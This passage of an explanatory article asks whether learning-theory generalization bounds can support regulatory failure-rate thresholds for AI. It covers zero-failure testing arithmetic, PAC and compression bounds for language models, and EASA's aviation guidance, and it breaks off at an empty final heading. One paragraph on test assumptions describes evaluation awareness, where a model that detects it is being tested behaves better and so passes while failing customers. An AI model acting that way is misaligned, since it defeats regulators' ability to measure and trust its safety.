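# Can guarantees from learning theory justify regulatory safety thresholds for AI?

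## The question and the statistics behind it

A regulatory safety threshold is a number, such as a maximum failure rate, that a system must meet before anyone may sell or use it. Engineers already use such numbers under IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems that sorts safety functions into levels by how often they may fail. Applying thresholds to artificial intelligence is harder because an AI system gets most of its behavior from data, so an inspector can learn little from its code about how often it will fail.

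Learning theory is the branch of mathematics that studies when a program trained on examples will also do well on new ones. Its theorems show that, with high probability, the error rate lies below some number, which looks like the kind of guarantee a regulator could use. Whether they can support a legal threshold depends on exactly what a developer would have to show. The evidence may instead have to come from random tests, operating records, proofs or clinical trials.

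Suppose a regulator allows an AI system to go on sale only if its developer shows *fewer than 1 dangerous failure in 10,000 uses, at 95% confidence*. Someone has to settle four things before applying this rule.

- **The harm.** Someone has to define "dangerous failure" tightly enough that two people looking at the same output would agree on whether it was one.
- **The failure rate**, here 1 in 10,000 per use. A limit per hour of use would be a different rule.
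- **The confidence level**, here 95%. It states how often the procedure behind the developer's claim would give a true claim if the developer repeated it on new samples.
- **The operating distribution**, meaning the mix of situations the system will meet in real use and how often each occurs.

The rule as written doesn't specify the operating distribution, which can determine whether a system passes. A diagnostic tool might fail on one adult in a million and one child in a hundred. In a clinic where 1% of patients are children, it would fail slightly more than once in 10,000 uses and break the rule. In a clinic where 0.1% are children, the same tool would fail about once in 90,000 uses and pass.

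The harm, the limit and the confidence level are choices that cannot be derived from statistics, and who should make them is a political question as much as a technical one. The operating distribution is a matter of fact. Usage records can help to estimate it, but a product that has never been on sale has none. Once all four are specified, statisticians can calculate how much testing the rule requires and whether a given set of results satisfies it.

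### Two ways to be wrong

Suppose a tester draws an independent random sample of cases from the operating distribution. Each kind of situation then turns up about as often as it does in real use, and no case influences another. The tester runs the system on every case and counts the dangerous failures.

The analysis starts from a null hypothesis, a claim that stands until the results provide strong enough evidence against it. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, point out that this can be any claim about a size, including a one-sided claim such as "at least this large", although many textbooks use "no effect". Here the natural null hypothesis is that the system does *not* meet the threshold, meaning its failure rate is 1 in 10,000 or higher, and the developer has to produce the evidence against it.

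The rule would not work if the null hypothesis were that the system is safe. A developer could then run 100 trials, see no failures, and say that nothing contradicts safety. A system that fails once in 1,000 uses, ten times the limit, would pass this test about 90% of the time.

When the null hypothesis is that the system does not meet the threshold, false approval (passing a system that does not meet it) is a type I error, and false rejection (turning away a system that does) is a type II error. The 95% in the rule caps the chance of false approval at 5% but does not cap the chance of false rejection. That chance depends on the test's power, which here is the probability that a system safer than the limit by a stated amount passes.

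### The arithmetic of a clean record

Write p for the failure rate. One trial goes well with probability 1 − p, so n independent trials all go well with probability (1 − p)^n. To hold the chance of false approval at α or below, the tester needs

(1 − p)^n ≤ α

at the limit itself, p = 1/10,000. Any worse system has a smaller chance of a clean run, so the limit is the hardest case. Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln α / ln(1 − p). With α = 0.05 the answer is 29,956 trials without a single dangerous failure. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives this figure for tests that try to provoke harmful output from AI models, along with 2,995 trials for a limit of 1 in 1,000 and 299 for 1 in 100.

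For small p, −ln(1 − p) is close to p, and −ln 0.05 is 2.996, so n is about 3/p. Conversely, after n trials with no failure, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. This is the rule of three, which James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand brought to medical readers in a 1983 article called *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) retell their example in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*. A dye used in X-ray imaging causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and the first 167 patients given a new dye have no reaction. Since 3/167 is 1.8%, that record is compatible with a risk twelve times that of the old dye.

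Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons who reported complication rates of zero to use the same formula. Drug regulators face the same limits. In the American guidance quoted in Beasley and Tamura's *What We Know and Do Not Know by Conventional Statistical Standards*, regulators ask for 1,500 patients exposed to a drug but do not expect that number to characterize side effects rarer than 1 in 1,000.

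What if one trial does go wrong? The tester then needs the probability of *at most one* failure to be 5% or less at the limit:

(1 − p)^n + n p (1 − p)^(n − 1) ≤ 0.05.

For 1 in 10,000 this gives 47,437 trials, 58% more than before. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, did the same calculation for software that shuts down a nuclear reactor. The target of 1 failure in 1,000 demands at 99% confidence required 4,603 demands without a failure, or 6,636 with one. *CORE-RL* (2026) uses the exact binomial calculation to certify control programs trained by trial and error, and warns that the number of runs needed climbs steeply as the observed failure rate approaches the limit.

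The larger test costs more, but it is kinder to good systems. The following chances of passing come from the two formulas above.

| True failure rate | No failure in 29,956 trials | At most one in 47,437 trials |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5,000 | 0.25% | 0.08% |
| 1 in 10,000 (the limit) | 5% | 5% |
| 1 in 20,000 | 22% | 31% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 74% | 92% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 97% | 99.9% |

A system with half the failure rate the rule allows still fails the zero-failure test 78% of the time. A developer who wants a fair chance of passing needs either a system with a failure rate well below the limit or a much bigger test.

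The tester also has to fix the plan beforehand. Suppose the plan was 29,956 clean trials, one trial fails, and the developer asks to carry on to 47,437. A system exactly at the limit now has two ways to pass, and its chance of passing rises from 5% to about 7.6%. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) lets testers look at results as they come in by using bounds that stay valid whenever they stop, though this takes somewhat more samples. Retaking the whole test is worse because, as Littlewood and Wright observe, a system that keeps repeating the same test will pass eventually, whatever its failure rate. A system at the limit needs 20 attempts on average, so a regulator who sees only the successful attempt learns very little.

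### What the 95% describes

Greenland and colleagues explain that the 95% figure for a pass describes the procedure, which produces true bounds at least 95% of the time over many valid uses. Any particular bound is either true or false, so the calculation does not support reading a pass as "there is a 95% chance that this system is safe".

A small invented example shows how far apart the two readings can be. Suppose developers submit only two kinds of system, good ones that fail once in 100,000 uses and bad ones that fail once in 5,000. From the table, a good system passes the zero-failure test with probability 0.74 and a bad one with probability 0.0025. If half of all submissions are bad, then among the systems that pass, about 0.3% are bad. If 99% of submissions are bad, the share is

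(0.99 × 0.0025) / (0.99 × 0.0025 + 0.01 × 0.74) ≈ 25%.

Both cases have the same test, clean record and confidence level, but the submissions differed before anyone tested them.

A statement about the probability that *this* system is safe is Bayesian, and the calculation above shows why it needs a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate before the test results come in. Littlewood and Wright show that with a prior that treats every failure rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely, the Bayesian method requires 29,955 clean trials, one fewer than the ordinary method. This near match may be why even specialists easily confuse the two readings. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, interpret 95% confidence as a better than 19-in-20 chance that the software meets its requirement, which is correct only with a prior of roughly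 this kind.

This prior is strange because it gives even odds that a finished product fails in more than half of its uses. Other priors that statisticians also describe as neutral give different answers. With the Jeffreys prior, a common choice, about 19,200 clean trials would be enough for the 1-in-10,000 rule. For the X-ray dye, Winkler and colleagues built a prior around the known risk of the old dye, and their 95% upper limit after the same 167 patients was 0.11% instead of 1.8%. They consider this a strength of the method because it makes people state what they know. In a licensing dispute it is also a weakness, because the developer and the regulator will probably choose different priors.

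### Training data, new cases and proofs

The standard form for such a claim in learning theory is a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the sample, the error is at most ε. The regulator's rule fits this form with ε = 1/10,000 and δ = 0.05, if "error" means a dangerous failure. But very different kinds of evidence can support a guarantee of this form.

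A generalization bound is an upper limit on how much worse a trained model does on new cases than on its training data, and calculating it requires no new cases. However, the developer selected the model because it did well on the training data. A model that had memorized 29,956 training examples would make no mistakes on them, and the rule of three would not give a valid limit on its error rate for new cases. The bound has to account for this selection, usually by holding for every model that training could have produced.

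A held-out test uses cases that played no part in building or choosing the model, so the calculation for a clean record applies without correction. *Improving Generalization Bounds for VC Classes Using the Hypergeometric Tail Inversion* (2021) makes the same distinction when it describes John Langford's "test bounds", which can evaluate a finished classifier but cannot guide its training.

Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a system satisfies a written specification for every input in a stated set. It involves no sampling, so it has no confidence level. It does not establish whether the specification captures the harm or whether the stated set covers the inputs that real users will supply. Proof can also reduce the amount of testing needed. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* considers a limit of one failure in a billion, for which sampling alone takes about three billion clean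 runs. If a proof rules out failure everywhere except in a fraction w of the operating distribution, the number of runs needed falls to a fraction w of that total. For the 1-in-10,000 rule, if a proof covered 90% of uses, the system could fail up to once in 1,000 times in the remaining tenth and still meet the rule, and 2,995 clean trials from that tenth would be enough to check this.

### What the calculation takes for granted

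The figure of 29,956 is only as good as five assumptions behind it.

*The test cases come from the same distribution as real use.* Suppose all of a system's failures lie in one kind of request, which is very rare in the test and very common among customers. Kaur uses this case to show that, without an assumption linking the two distributions, a test with no failures puts no upper limit on the failure rate in use. A difference between the cases tested and the cases met later is called distribution shift.

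The zero-failure test assumes that the trials are independent. Test writers often produce many variants of one template, and a system that handles one variant will tend to handle the others. With ten variants per template and a correlation of 0.1 between them, a standard correction that Kaur applies divides the sample size by 1.9, so 29,956 cases provide about as much information as 15,800 independent ones. Software that retains state between runs can violate the assumption more severely. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, describe a program whose internal counter overflows at the 65,536th run. It would pass the zero-failure test twice over and then fail with certainty. They conclude that the method rarely suits software. Ladkin and Littlewood are just as strict about the conditions but think that some software meets them, such as a protection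 system that restarts from the same state at every demand.

The result assumes that the system stays the same, so it holds only for the version tested. Any repair makes a new version, even if it fixes only the one fault that the test exposed. Littlewood and Wright note that a bad repair could raise the failure rate without limit.

*The tester can recognize the harm.* If the tester's checks miss half of all dangerous failures, a clean record supports a limit no lower than 2 in 10,000. Failures that nobody has thought of are a harder problem. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) addresses part of it by bounding the probability that the next case shows a type of failure not seen in any earlier case. Its simulation samples from 4,961 recorded sessions sorted under a fixed list of failure types, so it would still not count a type missing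 from the list.

*The system does not respond to being tested.* Reactor software responds the same way to identical sensor readings, whether they come from a simulator or a real pipe break. A general-purpose model, used for an open-ended range of tasks, may detect signs that a request is part of a test, which is called evaluation awareness. A model that behaves better when it detects such signs can complete 29,956 trials without a failure, or ten times as many, while its failure rate among customers stays above the limit.

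## Error bounds computed from training data

An aviation regulator has asked applicants to supply generalization bounds, which require no new test cases. *Generalization bounds for deep learning* (Valle-Pérez and Louis, 2020) traces the theory behind these bounds to Leslie Valiant, who introduced the PAC framework in 1984, and to Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, whose best-known paper on it appeared in 1971.

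Like the calculation for a clean test record, the framework assumes an independent random sample from the distribution that future cases will come from. The guarantee must hold for any such distribution, which is useful to a regulator, who rarely knows the operating distribution in detail. However, this requires a sample large enough for the least favorable distribution.

### Paying for the search

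The simplest PAC guarantee covers a finite set H of possible models, from which training picks one that makes no mistakes on n examples. As with a clean test record, any given model in H with a true error rate above ε gets all n examples right with probability below (1 − ε)^n, which is at most e^(−εn).

That would be enough for a model chosen before anyone drew the data. But training searches the whole of H, so the guarantee fails if *any* bad model fits all the examples by luck. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, a fact called the union bound. H contains at most |H| bad models, so the probability of failure is at most |H| e^(−εn). Keeping this at or below δ requires

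n ≥ (ln |H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

If H contains a single model, ln |H| is zero and the formula reduces to about 3/ε at 95% confidence, which is the rule of three. The term ln |H| therefore accounts for the extra data needed when the same data is used both to choose the model and to bound its error.

A neural network with one million parameters of 32 bits each has 2^32,000,000 possible settings, so ln |H| is about 22.2 million. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the formula requires about 2.2 billion training examples without a mistake, while a held-out test with no errors needs 299. For the rule of 1 failure in 10,000 uses, the formula requires about 222 billion examples and the held-out test needs 29,956. The confidence level accounts for almost none of the training requirement. Cutting δ from 5% to one in a million adds only about 1,100 examples to the 2.2 billion.

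### Counting labelings instead of models

Counting every parameter setting includes duplicates, because many settings produce the same answers. It also fails for models with continuous parameters, where |H| is infinite. Vapnik and Chervonenkis instead counted the different ways a class of models can label a given set of inputs. The VC dimension d is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible yes-or-no combination. Straight lines that divide a plane have a VC dimension of 3, because a line can separate three points (not all in a row) in every possible way, but no set of four points allows this.

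Once n is larger than d, the class can produce only a small fraction of the 2^n possible labelings, and the logarithm of their number grows roughly as d ln(n/d). That quantity takes the place of ln |H|. Leaving out some constants that would make it larger, the limit on the gap between true error and training error is

√((d ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n).

With d = 1,000,000, the gap can be as large as 0.55 at ten million examples and 0.09 at one billion. Random guessing on a yes-or-no task is wrong half the time, so a limit of 0.55 is useless even if the model made no training errors. Reducing the gap to 1 in 10,000 would take about 2 quadrillion examples. A version of the theorem for models with no training errors needs fewer examples, but still more than 100 billion.

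A d of about one million is not pessimistic for a network of this size. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) points out that VC dimension grows with the number of parameters, and that modern language models have billions of them.

### The random-label experiment

Large networks nevertheless do well on new data. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2017) largely ended the long-held hope that a better measure of the model class would close the gap between the bounds and the networks' actual error. Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues replaced every label in a standard set of 50,000 training photographs in ten categories with a random one, then trained standard image networks on the result. The networks still learned to reproduce the training labels without error, but on new images they could do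 no better than guessing, which is wrong 90% of the time.

The same network, trained in the same way on the same number of photographs, has a gap of 90 percentage points between training and test error when the labels are random and a far smaller gap when they are real. A bound that depends only on the model class and the number of examples is the same in both cases, so it must allow a gap of at least 90 points even for real labels, which makes it too loose to be useful. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) explains that a flexible network has some parameter settings that fit the training data but mislabel the test data, and others that fit both. A useful bound therefore has to take account of which setting training found.

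### Priors and compression

The repair is to stop treating all models alike. Before seeing the data, the developer assigns every model h a weight P(h), with the weights adding up to at most 1. In the union bound, each model then gets its own share, δP(h), of the allowed probability of failure. For an error rate between 0 and 1, the result is that with probability at least 1 − δ, every model in the set satisfies

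true error ≤ training error + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)).

The weights P are called a prior, but unlike a Bayesian prior, they don't have to represent anyone's beliefs. As long as the developer fixed P without using the sample, the bound remains valid even if P is a poor choice, though it will be loose.

A popular choice of P gives more weight to models with shorter descriptions. If a compressed copy of the model takes up C bits, ln(1/P(h)) is at most C ln 2 + 2 ln C, so the penalty depends on the compressed file's size. With one million training examples, keeping the penalty to 10 percentage points requires compressing the million-parameter network from 4 megabytes to about 3.6 kilobytes.

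Compression bounds correctly give no guarantee for a network that has memorized random labels. Fifty thousand random labels in ten categories contain about 166,000 bits of information, and no prior fixed in advance can encode them in much less. A network that reproduces them all therefore has a penalty of about 107 percentage points, so the bound guarantees nothing about its error. Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, saw the same contrast between patterned and random data in practice. They trained copies of a small language model on patterned and on random sequences of integers, then stored the weights with less and less precision. Recall of the random sequences fell much faster.

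PAC-Bayes bounds extend the idea from one model to a probability distribution over models. The developer fixes a prior distribution μ before seeing the data and afterwards chooses a second distribution ρ, called the posterior. Zitouni, Hennequin and colleagues (2026), in *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies*, give a general formula. For independent examples and a loss between 0 and 1, it implies

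average true error under ρ ≤ average training error under ρ + (KL(ρ‖μ) + ln(1/δ)) / κ + κ / (8n),

where κ is a positive number fixed in advance. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the posterior has moved from the prior. If ρ puts all its weight on one model and κ has its best value, the formula becomes the compression bound above. Otherwise the guarantee covers a system that draws its parameters at random from ρ, which is usually not the system the developer wants to sell.

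### What researchers have been able to compute

For years these formulas gave only vacuous bounds for real networks. Valle-Pérez and Louis call a bound vacuous if it limits the error rate only to 100% or more, since any model satisfies that. Researchers on language models usually apply another low standard, calling a bound non-vacuous if it guarantees a lower error rate than random guessing.

In 2017, Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy computed PAC-Bayes error bounds for neural networks trained to sort handwritten digits into two groups. After training the networks, they searched for a distribution over the weights that made the bound as small as possible. For one network, the upper bound on the error was about 16%, and the measured error was about 3%.

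Language models raise a new question about what to count as an error. During its main training, a language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in existing text. Its loss on each token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the actual next token. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is measured in bits, and a loss of 10 bits means the model gave the right token a probability of about 1 in 1,000.

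In their 2023 paper, Lotfi and colleagues computed the first non-vacuous bounds for language models, using the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 small architecture. To make the trained model fit in a small file, they adjusted only a small set of numbers, which a fixed procedure expands into all the weights. The upper bound on the model's next-token error rate was 96.41%, compared with an error rate of 99.99% for random guessing. The compressed model often wrote ungrammatical text. The ordinary model wrote reasonable sentences, but the bound on its loss was vacuous.

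In a 2024 paper, Lotfi and colleagues made the sample much larger by counting tokens instead of documents. Tokens in a document depend on one another, so the proof uses Azuma's inequality, which applies to sequences in which each step may depend on earlier ones. For Meta's LLaMA2-7B, they obtained upper bounds of 4.28 bits on the loss and 47.5% on the rate of wrong next-token guesses. The 70-billion-parameter version predicts text better but has a worse loss bound, above 6 bits, because its file is larger. These bounds assume that the contexts stay the same as in the sampled text and only the next token is redrawn, so they don't cover a customer's new prompt, which is a new context.

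*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) tightens the token-level bound by accounting for how much the loss varies from token to token. When developers scale up a model to make the best use of compute, the ratio of parameters to training tokens stays at about 1 to 20, while the variation in loss falls. The bound therefore improves with size, which helps explain why larger models don't simply memorize more. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) replaces the number of parameters with the number of internal features a model uses, which is about ten thousand instead of a billion or more. Its bounds are non-vacuous but still about twice the measured loss. With 32,000 calibration samples instead of 200,000, the bound for GPT-2 small becomes vacuous.

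| Source and model | Quantity | Upper limit | Measured | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dziugaite and Roy, digit network | Share of digits misclassified | about 16% | about 3% | 50% |
| Lotfi and colleagues, compressed GPT-2 small | Next-token loss, bits | 12.12 | 10.53 | 15.62 |
| Lotfi and colleagues, ordinary GPT-2 small | Next-token loss, bits | 70.76 | 4.35 | 15.62 |
| Finzi and colleagues, illustrative calculation | Next-token loss, nats (1 nat is 1.44 bits) | about 3.8 | about 2 | about 11 |
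| *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs*, GPT-2 small | Next-token loss, bits | 14.84 | 7.37 | 15.62 |
| *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs*, Gemma-2B | Next-token loss, bits | 13.60 | 6.43 | 17.97 |

*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (Than and Phan, 2025) reports error limits for 30 unmodified image networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million labeled photographs, but these results do not belong in this table. Each limit is the network's training error plus a penalty based on how many training images fall in each of 200 regions of the space of images. For one large network, the training error is 3.5%, the limit is 30.0% and the measured test error is 20.3%.

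With the most favorable way of drawing the regions, the penalty is 26.5 percentage points for every model. A lookup table could store the training photographs with their labels and give a wrong answer for any other image. Its training error would be zero, so the formula would limit its true error to 26.5%, but it would be wrong on practically every new image. Than and Phan state their theorem for models that may depend on the training data in any way, so the lookup table shows that the theorem is false as stated. The limits do hold for the 30 networks, where test error exceeds training error by at most 17 percentage points, but we know this only because the networks were tested on held-out images.

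### From predicting tokens to giving right answers

A regulator cares about what a system does, which next-token loss measures only indirectly. Zhu and colleagues bound the accuracy of finished answers, which is a more direct measure. They further trained Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, on mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database-query problems whose answers a program can check.

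A compression bound depends on the final model and not on how training found it, so the method first trains a large update to the base model without limiting its size. A second copy of the model, with very few adjustable numbers, then learns to imitate the first, and a last step rounds each of those numbers to one of five levels. The model picks each token at random, so the proof treats the random draws as an input alongside the problem. At 95% confidence, the guaranteed accuracy is 6 to 11 percentage points below the measured accuracy in all four domains. It is also 9 to 51 points above the base model's accuracy, so the bound shows that training taught the model something that carries over to new problems.

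This result is far better than the earlier ones because the bound adds a penalty only for the update, not for the base model's 4 billion parameters, which belong to the prior. The reported penalty of 7 to 8 points on 456,285 mathematics problems implies that the update fits in about a kilobyte.

The base model can serve as the prior only if it did not depend on the sample. The mathematics problems come from a collection published in 2024, and Qwen3.5 came out in 2026, so the base model may have seen many of them during its original training. If it did, the prior depends on the sample and the proof no longer applies. A company that trains an open model on private records would not have this problem.

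Zhu and colleagues also state that the penalty for the size of the update disappears when a finished model is tested on problems that had no influence on it. By their formula, 4,096 such problems with 64 answers each would leave a penalty of about 2.4 points. The training-based bound is several times looser and uses a hundred times as many problems. They add that their guarantee fails if the problems in use differ from those in training, and that nobody has shown that the necessary compression is possible for models much larger than theirs.

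### Average error and dangerous error

A bound on a model's average error rate also limits its rate of dangerous errors, because dangerous errors are a subset of all errors, but it provides no tighter limit. If a model's guaranteed accuracy is 80%, its rate of dangerous errors could be anything from zero to 20%. Two models with the same training error and the same file size get the same bound, even if one makes only harmless mistakes and the other would kill someone once in 100 uses.

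Errors also tend to cluster in certain parts of the input space, as Than and Phan find when they plot the errors of two ImageNet networks by region. A low average error can therefore occur alongside a high error rate for one group of users, as with the diagnostic tool that fails on children. Lotfi and colleagues themselves warn that generalization bounds may not capture problems such as bias.

Next-token loss is even further from a failure rate, because it measures how well a model predicts existing text, not how well it answers. Suppose a model's loss were 10 bits per token higher only on the texts that matter for safety, and these texts made up 1 in 10,000 of the total. The average loss would rise by 0.001 bits per token. The smallest gap between a limit and a measurement in the table is more than a thousand times larger. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that bounding the quality of the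 text a model generates may be more relevant.

Ranking models by their loss can favor the less safe one. Meta trained the chat version of LLaMA2 to hold a conversation and to refuse dangerous requests. This training made it slightly worse at predicting ordinary text, and the bound on its loss is 4.54 bits, compared with 4.28 for the version without the training. A regulator who approved models based on this bound would therefore favor the version that was not trained to refuse.

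Developers can apply the theory directly to dangerous errors. They can count each dangerous output as 1 and every other output as 0, and the formulas hold for that loss even if the model was trained for a different goal. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds (2026)* takes a step in this direction with bounds for a language-model-based classifier that separates hateful Twitter posts from others. Missing a hateful post is at least the kind of failure a regulator might want to limit.

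But the penalty does not shrink when the harm is rare. If an update is as small as the one for mathematics, with ln(1/P(h)) at about 5,000, and the model produced no dangerous output on any of the 456,285 training problems, the general formula still allows a dangerous failure rate of about 7%. The version for a perfect record allows about 1.1%, which is 110 times the limit of 1 in 10,000. Meeting that limit would take about 50 million training cases, each checked for dangerous output. If the cases were new, 29,956 of them, checked the same way, would be enough.

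### What defenders say

Many researchers study these bounds to understand why networks generalize, and most do not offer them as a replacement for testing. A loose bound that rises and falls with the actual error can be more useful for understanding generalization than an exact measurement that doesn't explain it. Valle-Pérez and Louis mention using bounds to choose a network's architecture and decide how much data to collect, where the trend matters more than the exact value.

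A bound can also guide training. Zitouni and colleagues work on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by acting and receiving rewards. Successive steps in such data depend on one another, so their bound accounts for how long the starting point continues to affect the process. Their algorithm recalculates the bound at intervals during training on simulated control tasks and uses it to guide exploration. Zhu and colleagues can split their bound into parts to see whether more data or better compression of the model would help more. They hope for what they call "verified specialization", in which an organization trains an open model on its own data and gets a guaranteed minimum accuracy before using it. Such a guarantee could be good enough for a task where 80% accuracy is acceptable and a mistake would do little harm.

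The other argument for these bounds is that data may be scarce. Cases held out for testing cannot be used for training, and a rare disease may provide only 2,000 cases. A bound computed from training data would let the developer use every case both to train the model and to bound its error. However, the penalty is largest when the sample is small. With 2,000 examples, keeping it to 10 percentage points requires a model that fits in about five bytes. A scoring rule with a few whole-number weights might qualify, but a neural network would not, unless nearly everything in it was learned from earlier, separate data. Neither method could establish a failure rate as low as 1 in 10,000 with this sample, since even 2,000 new cases without a failure would only limit the rate to about 0.15%.

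The union bound is most useful to a regulator when the number of models is small. Suppose a developer has 100 versions of a system, runs all of them on the same new cases and submits one with a clean record. The finite-class formula gives a sample size that accounts for this selection. With |H| = 100, the rule of 1 in 10,000 requires about 76,000 cases, instead of the 29,956 needed for a single model. Choosing among 100 versions therefore multiplies the required sample size by 2.5, while choosing among all settings of a million parameters multiplies it by about 7 million.

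## The aviation regulator that asked for generalization bounds

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) approves aircraft and aviation equipment. In guidance published in March 2024, EASA wrote that a company seeking approval for a machine-learning system "should provide quantifiable generalisation bounds".

EASA turned to learning theory because its usual methods don't work well on neural networks. For ordinary software, engineers trace each piece of code to a written requirement and check that their tests exercise all of it. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, point out that every input exercises all the neurons in a network to some degree, so a single test case can achieve 100% coverage. Engineers also can't trace an individual weight to a requirement.

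In 2020, EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss startup, published a study of this problem. Aviation Week's *EASA Teams On First Guidelines For Machine Learning In Aircraft* reported that its main proposal was "learning assurance", a framework that shifts much of the checking from the code to the data and the training process. The study also covered generalization bounds. A second joint study, EASA's *CoDANN II* (2021), developed the framework further. By then EASA had drafted its first guidance. In the draft, quoted by Aviation Today (2021), EASA said the main challenge was to guarantee that training on sampled data carries over to "unseen operational data".

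### What the 2024 guidance requires

The March 2024 document, Concept Paper Issue 02, covers systems that assist people or work alongside them. It is not law, but EASA can refer to it in individual certification projects. The sentence about bounds is Objective LM-04. A second objective, LM-14, is for the applicant to verify the bounds on test data.

EASA uses the PAC form and illustrates it with the same VC bound that gave a gap of 0.55 for a million-parameter network trained on ten million examples.

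LM-04 sets no values for ε or δ. The applicant proposes acceptable levels for the model's performance measures, which generally depend on the use. LM-04 is therefore not a safety threshold. A bound of 55 percentage points would meet its literal wording, since that bound is quantifiable.

Citing the 2020 study, the agency acknowledges that the bounds for large models are often too large without "an unreasonable amount of training data", though it allows that future bounds may be tighter. Until then, it suggests calculating bounds from test results. These bounds do not depend on the model's complexity, but they require a large test set in addition to the training data.

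For a network with a VC dimension of one million, limiting the gap to 1 percentage point at 95% confidence takes about 124 billion training examples by the first route and about 15,000 test cases by the second.

If the training bound required by LM-04 is vacuous, no test result can contradict it, so the regulator learns nothing from the check in LM-14. If the bound is tight, checking it takes a test set large enough to bound the error rate on its own.

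The comparison can still help find mistakes. Suppose a bound allows a gap of 3 points and the test shows a gap of 10. Unless the result is a fluke, the training and test data probably came from different distributions, or somebody miscalculated the bound. EASA asks applicants to explain any divergence between the test results and the figures they gave for LM-04.

### The data behind the bound

EASA treats two properties of the data as prerequisites for any bound. *Representative* data are an independent sample from the right distribution. *Complete* data cover all the conditions in which the system should work. To check completeness, an applicant could divide the range of conditions into boxes, for example by altitude and time of day, and count the data points in each.

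These goals can conflict, because a data set with equal numbers of examples in every box contains a much larger share of rare conditions than a real airline encounters. The guidance also lets applicants supplement real test data with synthetic cases at or beyond the limits of normal flight. These cases help find faults, but they are not a random sample of real flights, so an applicant calculating a failure rate has to leave them out or give them the small weight they have in the operating distribution.

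That requires knowing the distribution. EASA says that getting reliable information about it is one of the major difficulties in judging completeness, and that it is impossible to list every background a camera might see.

The test set also has to stay independent. EASA warns that if a developer changes the data or the training after seeing poor test results, the old test set may no longer be valid, because its results have influenced the choice of model. The developer may then need a new one.

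EASA does not accept systems that keep learning in use, and its guidance does not cover them. It considers formal methods a promising way to show that a model is robust, but says they currently appear "limited to local evaluations", meaning proofs about behavior near particular inputs.

EASA also excludes the most safety-critical uses for now. Aviation engineers assign software a level from A, where an error could contribute to a catastrophe, to E, where it would have no effect on safety. As Bezzecchi and colleagues explain, EASA will initially accept machine learning only in components at level C or lower. So nobody has to use a generalization bound to show that a system meets aviation's strictest target, one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours.

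### Trying the bounds on aviation systems

EASA commissioned a research project, Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), to find practical ways of meeting these objectives. In the project description, *The research objectives and expected outcome*, EASA asked for "guarantees" on generalization, data and robustness. Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis spent two years on the work and published the results as the MLEAP Consortium in *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024).

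They used three aviation tasks:

- **Transcribing air traffic control.** A speech-recognition model writes down controllers' spoken instructions despite noise, fast speech and a range of accents. The target was a word error rate of 10%.
- **Inspecting aircraft.** An image model looks for damage such as dents and lightning strikes. The target was 95% accuracy.
- **Avoiding collisions between drones and other aircraft.** The ACAS Xu system stores its advice in large lookup tables, and a neural network has to reproduce them.

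The researchers reviewed existing generalization bounds, selected those that suited the aviation tasks, and tried them on small models and data sets before applying them to the tasks themselves. Some of the bounds gave precise limits on the generalization gap for moderately sized networks, but the results for deep networks were inconclusive.

The bounds also behaved differently across network architectures, so the researchers could not draw general conclusions from any one method. The MLEAP Consortium warns that some measures based on the size of a network's weights correlate negatively with generalization. A regulator that used such a measure to compare two networks would tend to prefer the one that does worse on new cases.

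The precise results for smaller networks are encouraging, but they depend on the data meeting the theory's assumptions, which the project had trouble checking. The researchers identified more than 15 factors that affect whether a data set is complete and representative. None of the tools they tested could isolate even a few of these factors, and experts had to interpret every tool's results carefully. An applicant could therefore have a precise bound for a small network but be unable to show that it applies to real flights.

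The consortium also questions what a figure such as 95% accuracy means if we don't know how the errors are distributed. If lightning strikes caused 5% of all damage, an inspection model could miss all of that damage and still find the other 95%. A tight generalization bound would show that this performance, including the failure to detect lightning damage, carries over to new aircraft.

For these reasons, the project recommends supplementing the bounds with statistical hypothesis tests, simulations of different scenarios, detailed error analysis and conformal prediction. Conformal prediction uses held-out examples to give each output a set or range of possible answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate, such as 95% of the time. Like a test on new cases, it needs examples that resemble real use, and its guarantee usually holds only on average over all cases.

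### What happened to the objective

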